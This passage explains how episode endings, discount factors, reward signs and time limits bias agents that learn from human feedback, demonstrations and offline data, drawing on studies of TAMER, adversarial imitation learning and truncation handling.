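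Teachers do reduce their praise, but slowly. In a second experiment, the dog followed a script in which it gradually learned the route. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a shorter first report, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found that 24 of 37 people still gave a net reward for the six-step circuit after two days of perfect performance. In a version of the experiment with seven perfect days, the average reward for the circuit was no longer distinguishable from zero, although people still praised the correct steps.

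These dogs could not exploit a loop, so their teachers never had to respond to one. Ho and colleagues therefore ran a third set of experiments in which real learning algorithms controlled the dogs and children, and they report that teachers showed the same strong bias towards using feedback as communication.

A teacher's response to an action also depends on what the learner did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment in which people judged the same behaviour by a dog after different histories. The average response was slightly positive (9.8) if the dog had behaved badly before and negative (−18.3) if its earlier behaviour had been all right, so no fixed function of state and action can reproduce both responses.

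This matters most after the teacher has left. A person who sees an agent circling may stop praising it, but a frozen reward function keeps giving the same reward, as it did for the mountain car. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a training framework in which a person rates the agent from −1 to 1 as it acts, the program adds these ratings to a sparse reward given at the end of the task, and a learned model supplies the ratings once the person stops. Whether such an agent has an incentive to delay finishing depends on the size of the final reward and how generous the person's ratings were.

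Tests with simulated teachers can miss the problem. In a study reported in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded behaviour and often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores under the task's own reward. Simulated raters did not do this. A method's success with simulated raters therefore does not show that it can handle the way people rate.

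### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task, in which reaching the water took the frog straight back to the start cell and later rewards still counted.

In the earlier example, a move towards the goal earns 1 point and a move back earns −0.5, so an agent that keeps completing the route now receives a point on every move. At γ = 0.99, repeating the route is worth 100 points, while stepping back and forth is still worth 24.6.

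This time, 107 people trained frogs. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 frogs reached the water five times within 300 moves, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Success no longer fell as γ rose, except at γ = 1, which designers generally avoid in continuing tasks. Praise was also no longer linked to failure, and when γ was 0.9 or lower, the successful frogs tended to have the more generous trainers.

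Knox and Stone ran the two maze experiments at different times with different workers, so other differences could have affected the results. The groups with γ = 0 help check this, because their agents ignore the future and are unaffected by whether the episode ends. At γ = 0, the later group did slightly worse, but not significantly, so better trainers probably don't explain the improvement at γ = 0.99.

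Knox and Stone ran a cleaner comparison with the mountain car, using the same 19 frozen reward functions and the same learning algorithm and changing only what happened at the hilltop. When the hilltop led back to the start instead of ending the episode, the car did significantly better at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. At γ = 0.99, it took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode, out of a maximum of 400. Since the trainers' rewards were identical in both versions, the ending must have caused a large part of the earlier failure.

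Far-sighted frogs trained at γ = 0.99 were also better than the others at finding a new route to the water. Knox and Stone took the frogs that had learned the task and placed them in ten cells off the shortest route, some of which they might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful frogs found the water from all ten cells. Knox and Stone then blocked the usual route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 12 at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

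A frog that finds its way around a new obstacle has learned where the water is, while one that only follows the trainer's moves gets stuck. The first of these two tests is less conclusive because frogs with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training.

### When the agent plans less thoroughly

A program can recalculate the value of 30 cells many times a second, but most real tasks have far too many states for this. Knox and Stone therefore tested a second planner that mainly updated cells near the frog, by simulating sequences of up to 40 moves from its current position. Many common learning algorithms have a similar bias towards nearby states.

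With γ = 0.99 and a continuing task, the thorough planner needed an average of 93 moves to first reach the water, and the local planner needed 272. Knox and Stone trace this to the frog's initial values all being zero. Because most human reward is positive, the cells around the frog soon had values above zero, while distant cells stayed at zero. The frog kept returning to familiar cells, so it never got the rewards near the water that would have corrected its estimates.

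Here the agent fails to find the goal rather than learning to avoid it, but positive reward contributes to both problems. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but a frog that tries everything seems to ignore its trainer, who may become frustrated.

With the local planner, making the task continuing did not clearly improve overall success. It may have helped frogs keep to the best route once they had found it. In the continuing version, 4 of 11 such frogs later went back to worse routes, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version, though this difference could still be chance (p = 0.09). The mountain car's algorithm also had a local bias, and making its task continuing did not fully solve the problem. Its performance still declined at discount factors above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

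In the last experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit, closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the episode, so a trainer who only punished could teach the frog to jump in. All the frogs had γ = 0.99, and 14 to 16 people trained each combination of planner and task. With the thorough planner, the continuing version did significantly better than the episodic one on all three measures of success. This comparison had the advantage of using groups from the same experiment.

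In the episodic version with the pit, significantly more frogs reached the water ten times with the local planner than with the thorough one (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suggest that the local planner was less likely to discover the positive circuits. If so, improving an agent's planning without changing its objective can make it less likely to reach its goal. The groups were small, but the explanation fits the behavior of the mountain car, which drove well until it had learned more about its rewards.

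### What each remedy gives up

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier conference paper on the two episodic experiments, Knox and Stone suspected that γ = 0 would generally work best. After the continuing experiments, they recommended that an agent either be short-sighted or experience the task as continuing if its trainer might want to teach it to reach a goal. They favoured short-sighted agents for applications at the time and continuing tasks for research.

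A short-sighted agent is easier to build, since it only has to predict the trainer's next response. But the trainer must teach it every move, because a reward at the goal has no effect on the moves that lead there. The agent also can't work out a better route than the one it was taught. In the blocked maze, no frog with a discount factor below 0.9 found a way round.

A continuing task allows the agent to look ahead, but the evidence that this works with human teachers is strongest in a 30-cell maze with a nearly perfect planner. It also works only if the route to the goal earns more reward than the loop. The teachers in Ho and colleagues' study who rewarded every step on the path would give a dog as much reward for walking back and forth as for walking towards the house. A continuing task wouldn't remove that tie, and neither would making the agent short-sighted, because a step in the wrong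 direction would bring the same immediate reward as a step in the right one.

Another option is to make all human reward negative, so that no loop can have a positive total. Knox and Stone reject this because the designer would have to know in advance that every ending is a success, and ending in the pit was not a success. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) adds that trainers use praise and criticism differently, so dropping praise may leave the agent with less information, particularly in complex tasks.

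Eggers and colleagues tried correcting the teacher's feedback instead. Their program compares a person's feedback with the task's own reward, and if the person too often praises bad moves, it randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. In a small grid world where two thirds of the feedback was positive, this raised the agent's scores, though not above zero within ten episodes. The method needs a separate reward function to check the feedback against, and people often teach by hand because no such function exists. It also addresses a different fault. TAMER's agent goes wrong because the teacher has praised the wrong moves, rather than because it is circling for future praise, which it is too short-sighted to do.

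Ho and colleagues' findings suggest a more fundamental change: to stop treating praise as reward. They describe a learner that uses all the feedback so far to infer which behaviour the teacher most probably has in mind, then carries it out. Because this learner never adds up praise, it gains nothing by looping or by avoiding the end of the task. However, it needs a correct assumption about what praise means. If it assumes that every reward marks the right move, the teachers who praised any step on the path would mislead it too.

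## How endings bias agents that learn from demonstrations

Many programs that learn from demonstrations turn them into a reward function and then train an agent to maximise it. The agent may then get more reward by prolonging the episode, or by cutting it short, than by doing what the demonstrator did. This can happen even though the demonstrator, unlike a teacher who scores the learner, gives no praise that the agent could collect by repeating the same actions.

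### Turning demonstrations into rewards

The simplest way to use demonstrations is **behavioural cloning**, which trains an agent to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Because it doesn't add up rewards, it gives the agent no incentive to seek or avoid an ending. But small errors carry the agent into states the demonstrator never visited, where its predictions get worse.

In **adversarial imitation learning**, the agent practises while a second program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's steps from those of the demonstrator, usually called the expert. The discriminator receives one step at a time, made up of a state and an action, and estimates the probability D that it came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent earns most for steps that look like the expert's. If the agent matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator can do no better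 than estimate 0.5 for every step.

The designer still has to choose a formula that converts D into a reward. Three are common:

| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rank steps in the same order. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, explain that if all episodes have the same length, maximising each formula makes the agent's behaviour resemble the expert's, by a different measure of resemblance in each case. (They also warn that some papers define D as the probability that a step did *not* come from the expert, which swaps the formulas.)

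When episodes can end early, the sign of the reward matters. D lies between 0 and 1, so −ln(1 − D) is always positive and ln D is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the usual algorithms also give zero reward after an episode ends, often implicitly. With the positive formula, the agent loses future reward however the episode ends, which produces **survival bias**, a tendency to prolong episodes. With the negative formula, it avoids further penalties however the episode ends, which produces **termination bias**, a tendency to end episodes early.

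The demonstrations don't affect the sign of the reward under either formula. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 at every step. At γ = 0.99, an episode that never ends then has a discounted return of about 69 under the positive formula and −69 under the negative one.

### A loop that beats the demonstration

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent moves from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, and to state 2 again before reaching the goal.

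The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = 0.5 and the agent earns 0.69 for it. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3 and its reward is 1.10. The expert never moves back, so that move earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the looping route has a return of 2.44. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the move from 1 to 2 earned less than about 0.022, but it earns more than thirty times that.

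Training the discriminator further is of limited help. If the agent loops forever, it never makes the final move, so the discriminator assigns an ever higher probability D that this move comes from the expert, and the reward for finishing, −ln(1 − D), rises. But endless looping from state 2 is worth about 34.5, and the reward for finishing exceeds that only when D is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Programs also often cap the reward to keep training stable, as Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) note in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*.

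Jena and colleagues also derive a more general condition. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward R for every expert move and nothing for any other. One move from the goal, finishing earns R. Stepping away and back forever earns

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²),

which is larger than R whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is almost 50 times as large.

Kostrikov and colleagues found the effect in simulated robots. People used virtual reality to demonstrate two tasks: moving a robot arm to one of three blocks in as few steps as possible, and pushing one block next to another. With the positive reward formula and the usual reward of zero after the ending, the agent completely failed to reproduce the behaviour, even with 600 demonstrations.

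The same bias can make a learner look better than it is. In Hopper, a standard test problem, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues used no demonstrations and fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step gave the same positive reward. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. It had learned to stay upright because falling ended the episode and cut off further reward. The same effect may explain part of the usual method's success on Hopper.

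### Giving the ending a learned reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, has the discriminator score the ending too. The program adds one more step to every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's, in an artificial absorbing state marked by a flag. The discriminator scores this step like any other, and the agent's return counts the resulting reward as if it repeated forever after the ending.

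In the example with two states and a goal, the expert's episode now has three steps and the looping agent's has five. The values of D become 0.45 for the move from 1 to 2, and 0.625 for both the move to the goal and the absorbing state. Counting the rewards after the ending, the direct route is worth 97.7 and the detour 96.4. Looping no longer increases the agent's return, since it only delays the reward that follows reaching the goal.

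With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. The change also discourages the agent from falling when the expert never falls, because the discriminator learns to associate the absorbing state with the agent, and the reward for that state drops.

Orsini and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, training more than 500,000 agents with different combinations of settings on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, a fall or a dropped object ended the episode early, so longer episodes went with better behaviour. The positive formula did much better than the others on these five tasks, but its advantage disappeared when the learned ending was added. They conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitating the expert.

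### When some endings are failures

Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses the same absorbing state for every ending, so if a task can end in either success or failure, both outcomes earn the same reward from then on. The discriminator can still give a low score to the move that caused the failure, but that score covers only one step, while the absorbing state's reward covers every step after it. Jena and colleagues argue that the agent may therefore fail to distinguish a successful ending from an unsuccessful one. They also object that the method requires changes to the environment, which aren't always possible.

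Their alternative is the formula in the last column of the table above, ln D − ln(1 − D), which they call a **neutral reward** because it can be positive or negative. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for an expert move and −R for any other. Endlessly stepping away from the goal and back is now worth −R + γR − γ²R + …, or −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than the R for finishing. Ending the episode with a wrong move gives −R, which is also worse than finishing.

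Jena and colleagues compared the methods in five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent only has to walk to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and open a door. Both end only in success or when time runs out. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. These are the success rates after training:

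| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ln D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| ln D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral reward | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive formula, episodes ran until the time limit in all five worlds. The same algorithm with the same demonstrations usually succeeded under the negative formula, so the tasks were not too hard for it. This is strong evidence of survival bias. The row with D fixed at 0.5 shows the effect of termination bias alone. A constant penalty was enough for perfect success in Empty, where reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode before the time limit.

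Discriminator-Actor-Critic's 26% in GoToDoor is about what an agent would achieve by opening doors regardless of colour, which fits the objection. But each figure in the comparison comes from only three training runs with 20 test episodes each. Jena and colleagues also wrote their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which learns only from fresh experience. The original reuses stored experience, so it might have done better.

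The neutral reward can also bias the agent. An earlier imitation method called AIRL uses the same formula, which Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised. Early in training, the agent is clumsy, and the discriminator easily distinguishes its steps from the demonstrator's. D is then low for most of the agent's steps, so most of its rewards are negative even though the formula is symmetrical, and the agent learns to end the episode.

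Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found this pattern in simulated robots. Scores were scaled so that the expert gets about 1. Agents trained with the neutral reward scored almost zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, three walking or hopping tasks that can end early. Agents trained with the positive formula scored between 1.07 and 1.10 on Ant and Walker2d and 1.01 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where no fall can end an episode, agents did well with all three formulas. On a sixth task, agents trained with the neutral reward did poorly with one learning algorithm and very well with another.

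In most of Wang's tasks, staying upright is part of what the expert does, so a bias towards long episodes helps. Results from these tasks therefore can't show that survival bias is less widespread than people had thought, as Wang suggests it may be. Jena and colleagues chose tasks in which success ends the episode, and the positive formula failed almost completely on them. The two studies reached different conclusions about which formula is best because their tasks favour opposite signs.

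### Three states and two opposite tests

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of very small tasks, each meant to expose a single fault in programs that learn from people. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, together distinguish imitation from bias. Both have three states. The agent always moves from the first state to the second. From there it can go back to the first or move to a terminal state, which ends the episode. If it never enters the terminal state, the episode stops after ten steps.

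In EarlyTerm+, every state gives a reward of +1, so the expert moves back and forth until time runs out. In EarlyTerm−, every state gives a reward of −1, so the expert ends the episode as soon as it can. The learner gets the expert's behaviour but not the rewards. A learner that really imitates the expert should pass both tests. One with survival bias should pass only EarlyTerm+, and one with termination bias should pass only EarlyTerm−.

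Freire and colleagues tested three published implementations of GAIL, the original adversarial imitation method, with 15 training runs each. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−, because their agents had learned to stay. A random agent leaves about half the time it gets the chance. The third implementation succeeded in EarlyTerm− but did worse than random in EarlyTerm+.

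All three programs have the same name, and each had expert demonstrations of the right behaviour. A comparison between them on a task with early endings could therefore depend on which sign each programmer chose. Testing on only one of the two tasks would also have made some of the programs look perfect.

A program that learned from preferences between short clips failed in a different way, with results that ranged from expert to random between runs. It compared clips of equal length and did not account for behaviour that ends the episode. Since every state is worth the same, all the clips tied. As in the earlier cases of an undetermined constant, the comparisons didn't determine the sign of the reward, so the agent kept its random initial reward function.

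### What an ending gives away

The way a task ends can help even a learner without either bias, because the choice to end an episode when a robot falls or a car reaches a hilltop contains information about the task. As the CartPole and MountainCar examples showed, a constant reward with the right sign can be enough to solve such a task.

The documentation of imitation, the software library that gives those examples, argues that tests of imitation and reward learning on such tasks can be deeply misleading. Learning the reward's sign correctly is weak evidence of how a method will do on a real task whose endings are less informative. A method that happens to favour the right sign may beat an unbiased one for that reason alone.

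According to the documentation, Discriminator-Actor-Critic doesn't solve this problem because it only lets all methods exploit the information equally. In Hopper, for example, the discriminator receives an absorbing-state flag that directly shows which episodes ended in a fall. An agent can therefore learn to avoid falling without learning much about how the expert hops.

The library's developers therefore recommend testing only on fixed-horizon tasks. By default, the software stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or its preference-learning method on episodes of varying length. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning or DAgger, a related method, because both learn from individual steps and can't exploit the length of an episode.

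Users can switch the check off, and the documentation accepts three reasons for doing so. A researcher may want to study the bias itself, a programmer may want to test that the software runs, or the task's ending condition may be trivial compared with the behaviour to be learned. For example, if a robot must solve a Rubik's cube, ending the episode when the robot falls over reveals very little about the solution, though researchers should still disclose the ending condition.

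Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had removed such endings for the same reason in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to test whether agents could learn from human judgements alone, but found that endings gave away information about the task even when the agent could not see its reward. In the simulated robot tasks, they replaced the ending after a fall with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from feedback. Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that the game had ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. When a program stood in for the human judges, they replaced that signal with a penalty in every game except Pong.

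Fixed horizons slow training because the agent spends part of each episode in situations where its actions no longer matter. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps for simulated robots. They dropped the fixed length in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because it significantly worsened performance.

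Information about how an episode ended is a problem in a test of imitation, but it can be useful to an agent that only has to do its task. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) uses it deliberately to train agents that learn to reach goals by comparing the futures that followed different actions. A failure removes part of the future, and the usual comparison doesn't account for how much is missing, so it overestimates risky actions. Correcting for the missing part improved both survival and success at reaching goals in navigation and walking tasks, and the only extra information required was whether an episode had ended in failure.

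### Learning from where the recordings stop

Recorded data can carry the same kind of information without expert demonstrations. In **offline reinforcement learning**, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and their rewards, without trying actions itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on these false rewards still learned to hop well, and sometimes did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

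Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, most offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they give low values to actions whose consequences don't appear in the data. So the agent prefers behaviour that keeps it within the recorded situations for a long time, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. Second, a Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so in most of these datasets the longest recordings are also the best ones. An agent that stays within the data therefore stays upright, whatever the rewards are.

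For the runs with false rewards, Li and colleagues removed the steps marked as endings from the Hopper and Walker2d data. The agents had no explicit signal that a fall had occurred, but they were still biased by where the recordings stopped.

This survival instinct can lead an agent to its goal. In one example, an agent must cross a grid to reach a key without touching lava. Recordings in which the agent touched the lava ended early, while the key was an absorbing state, where the agent could stay forever. An agent trained with a pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three kinds of false reward, but behavioural cloning on the same data failed. Unlike the charging robot's dock, the key is treated as a place where the agent can stay, so a preference for staying leads the agent to it.

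Li and colleagues found something similar in 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. For each task, they recorded 10 attempts by a hand-written controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps, while successful ones carried a signal that made the algorithms treat them as episodes of unlimited length. With false rewards, two strongly pessimistic algorithms generally did at least as well as behavioural cloning. With the random rewards, the long failed attempts had usually collected more reward than the successful ones, yet the agents still learned to succeed.

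The effect depends on the data and the algorithm. All HalfCheetah recordings have 1,000 steps, so their length contains no information, and agents trained on false rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour in the data. The exception was data from an expert, where staying within the recordings amounts to copying the expert. The effect was also weaker when the recordings came from many different policies, because agents then had more ways to stay within the data, not all of them good. One popular algorithm failed almost completely on Walker2d when trained on false rewards.

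After training around 16,000 agents, Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also train their offline algorithms on false rewards. If the score hardly changes, the algorithm's success may come from the structure of the data rather than its ability to maximise reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' Hopper agent with the untrained discriminator provided the same kind of check for imitation learning.

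### Whether newer methods still have these biases

Some newer imitation methods have no separate discriminator. IQ-Learn, a leading example, learns the value of each action directly from demonstrations, and the reward is only implied by those values. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) pointed out that IQ-Learn still assumes zero reward after an ending, as older methods did. Their version corrects this and outperformed other methods, particularly in tasks with absorbing states. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to train drones to fly at high speed using vision, and a separate part of its method deals with absorbing states.

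Chirra and colleagues' experiments show that the bias also persists in adversarial methods. On MinAtar, the neutral reward and ln D both performed poorly. Chirra and colleagues think this is probably because these formulas give mostly negative rewards, which encourages agents to end the game early. On simulated robots with fixed-length episodes, which agents could not end early, the neutral reward did slightly better than the positive formula.

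The same study used a language model to search for a better formula. The model combined and modified existing formulas, and the search evaluated 200 candidates on the game Space Invaders. If x stands for ln D − ln(1 − D), the winner was

r = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × [tanh(x) + 1].

The new formula reduced the distance from the expert's behaviour by 20% compared with the positive formula, and it did best overall on games and robots not used in the search. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to how it rewards poor behaviour. At x = −2, which is typical of nearly random play, the positive formula still gives a reward of 0.127 per step, while the new one gives only about 0.002.

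But the new formula never gives a negative reward. It gives 0.25 per step when D is 0.5, and at most 1 on any step, including the last. At γ = 0.99, an agent that kept receiving 0.25 would get a discounted total of 25, so with zero reward after the ending it should still have a strong reason not to finish. Chirra and colleagues' results can't rule this out because playing for longer generally helps in the games they used, so a task that ends in success would be a better test.

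Robot manipulation has many such tasks. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robots. Their method learns a reward that is positive for the expert's actions in familiar situations. They warn that when success ends the episode, agents with positive learned rewards have an incentive to "stay alive" and never complete the task. To prevent this, they limit the size of the reward and shift it so that it is always negative.

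With this method, success on a threading task rose from 14% to 92%, and a real robot learned to push a cube along a track after about 28 minutes of practice. Making the reward always negative works here because the designers knew that the signal ending an episode in their simulated tasks meant success. In a task that could also end in failure, the same reward would encourage the robot to fail quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues wanted to spare designers from choosing a reward's sign for each task, but Scherer and colleagues still chose it by hand eight years later.

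## Time limits mistaken for real endings

In most of the cases so far, the agent ended the episode itself, for example by reaching a goal or falling over. A time limit used only to organise training causes a different problem if the algorithm treats it as a true termination and assigns zero value to everything afterwards.

### One state with two values

Suppose the charging robot stands still and earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the training program stops each episode after ten steps. Without the time limit, standing still would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If only the reward before the cut-off counts, it is worth 6.51 with ten steps left, 1 with one step left and 0 once time is up. But the robot observes only its cell, not the clock, so its table has one entry for all these situations.

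On the first nine steps, the target for this entry is 1 + 0.9V. On the tenth, the target is just 1. With a small step size, the entry settles near the value that matches the average target:

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V, so V ≈ 5.26.

This estimate is about right only when seven steps are left. If the robot's real job has no deadline, the estimate is about half the true value.

The time limit looks to the robot like a one-in-ten chance of the episode ending on every step. Pardo and colleagues point out that this apparent chance depends on the agent's own behaviour. If an agent spends a whole episode of T steps in its starting state, the apparent chance of the episode ending on each step there is 1/T. If it always leaves at once, it never reaches the limit in that state, so the apparent chance is zero.

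This can prevent the robot from settling on a policy. Suppose it stands beside the dock, and docking earns 8 points. While it docks immediately, it rarely reaches the time limit, so waiting one step and then docking seems to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. That is more than 8, so the robot starts to wait. Now one waiting step in ten reaches the limit, and the estimate for waiting falls towards 1 + 0.81 × 8 = 7.48. Docking looks better again, so the robot returns to it and the cycle repeats.

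### When the deadline belongs to the task

If the task really lasts a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues' remedy is to show the agent the time remaining. The robot then learns a separate value for each number of steps left, and a value of zero at the deadline is correct. (With 8 points for docking, it would wait for nine steps and dock on the tenth, the late finish described earlier.)

One of their experiments used a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. The agent had three steps, each move cost 1 point, and standing still was free. An agent without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. It valued the cell beside the larger goal at 49 points. For cells farther away, one move in three fell on the last step, after which the agent could earn nothing more. The estimate for each of these cells was therefore two thirds of the discounted estimate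 for the next cell toward the goal, minus 1. This gave about 31, 20 and 12 points for cells two, three and four moves from the goal, although an agent four moves away couldn't reach it in three steps and would only lose points by setting off. The agent with a clock stayed where it was when time was too short.

In another experiment, a car was stuck in a queue nine places from an exit. On each step, it could stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving up a place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash. Only reaching the exit earned a reward. An agent with a clock learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance left. Agents without one could only learn a fixed mixture of staying and overtaking for each position. Different training runs produced different mixtures, none of them optimal.

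Pardo and colleagues also compared agents with and without a clock on 19 standard control tasks, using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The clock significantly improved scores and the stability of training. At γ = 0.99, the two kinds of agent often performed equally well at first, but then the one without a clock stopped improving. As it got better at avoiding falls, it reached the time limit more often and so received more conflicting targets. At γ = 1, the performance of the agent without a clock often collapsed.

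In Hopper, the one-legged robot task, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, to gain a little distance. At γ = 1, the agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright. The agent with a clock had the same rewards and did hop forward, which suggests that the confused values, rather than the rewards, caused the other agent's apparent goal avoidance.

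### When the deadline exists only for training

A final leap is a poor habit if the robot should keep hopping after the time limit. Bootstrapping from the last state fixes this. For the standing robot, the tenth step then has the same target as the others, 1 + 0.9V, and the estimate V rises to the correct value of 10.

With this change, a Hopper agent that trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. Pardo and colleagues also designed a task in which a ball pushes a cube to a target, after which a new target appears. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped at the limit reached far more targets than the one that didn't.

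The change also helps algorithms that store past experience and reuse it. How often an agent reaches the time limit in a given state depends on its policy, so stored cut-offs become misleading as the policy changes. Pardo and colleagues repeated an experiment by Zhang and Sutton in which an agent crossing a grid learned much worse when it stored more experience. Once they bootstrapped at the 200-step limit, the agent learned faster and the amount stored made almost no difference.

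Bootstrapping depends on a good estimate of the last state's value. If every episode starts in the same place and stops early, the agent may never experience later states, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state. They also acknowledge that many agents do well without either remedy. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, or the agent may observe something that changes with time, such as distance travelled.

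Correct bootstrapping can also expose a fault in the reward. The robot that alternated between waiting and docking for 8 points would now value waiting at 10, so it would never dock. The mistaken zero had partly hidden that the docking reward was too small.

### Two signals instead of one

With the separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals that Gymnasium has returned since version 0.26, a program can bootstrap at time limits but not at real endings. The Farama Foundation contrasts the incorrect target, based on the old "done" signal, with the corrected one, in code equivalent to:

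- Incorrect: target = r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)
- Corrected: target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

Each signal is 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't. When the standing robot reaches the training time limit, "done" is 1 but "terminated" is 0. If V(s′) is 10, the first formula gives a target of 1 and the second gives 10.

### Episodes whose length depends on the agent

Episode length can distort learning even when no time limit is involved. In many tasks, an episode lasts until the agent reaches a target, so its length varies and depends on the agent's policy. This matters for **policy-gradient methods**, which adjust a policy directly, making actions that lead to higher returns more likely. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, show that a common formula for these adjustments leaves out a factor:

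∇J = E[N + 1] × E[ ∇log π(s, a) × Q(s, a) ]

J is the expected return, and ∇J is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises J fastest. π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking that action. The first average, E[N + 1], is the average number of steps in an episode, a factor that the usual formula omits. The second average weights each state by how often the agent visits it.

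The factor is needed because an average over visited states doesn't reflect how long episodes last. If two policies both earn −1 per step, but one takes 10 steps and the other takes 100, their averages are equal but their returns are −10 and −100. Algorithms that sum the terms over whole episodes don't need the factor, since longer episodes contribute more terms.

The missing factor is the average episode length, which changes as the agent learns. Omitting it divides every adjustment by the current average length, so an agent that starts with very long episodes learns in tiny steps at first and in much larger ones as its episodes get shorter. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, can't absorb this change if it is fixed, although researchers often treat the factor as a constant that it can absorb.

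Ribera Borrell and colleagues tested this on three tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each formula separately. In a version of the mountain car task, episodes shrank from about 10,000 steps to about 100 during training, so the usual formula's effective learning rate rose roughly a hundredfold. Both correct versions, the one with the factor and the one that adds up whole episodes, did significantly better. They also learned faster with a simulated two-joint arm, and about twice as fast on a molecular dynamics problem.

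The missing factor changes the size of each adjustment but not its direction, so it affects how well the agent learns rather than which policy is best. The experiments used plain gradient ascent, and the gain may be smaller with optimisers that rescale their own steps. The theory also assumes that every episode eventually ends, so it doesn't cover an agent that loops forever to avoid its goal.

### Answers cut off at a token limit

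When reinforcement learning trains a language model, an episode is often one answer to a question. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training program stops it at a maximum number of tokens. The reward usually depends only on the final result, so if the model reaches the limit before giving a result, even sound reasoning receives no reward or a penalty.

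Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer the same question several times. It makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Because GRPO doesn't estimate the value of unfinished answers, it can't bootstrap from the point where an answer was cut off, so the designer needs another way to handle cut-off answers.

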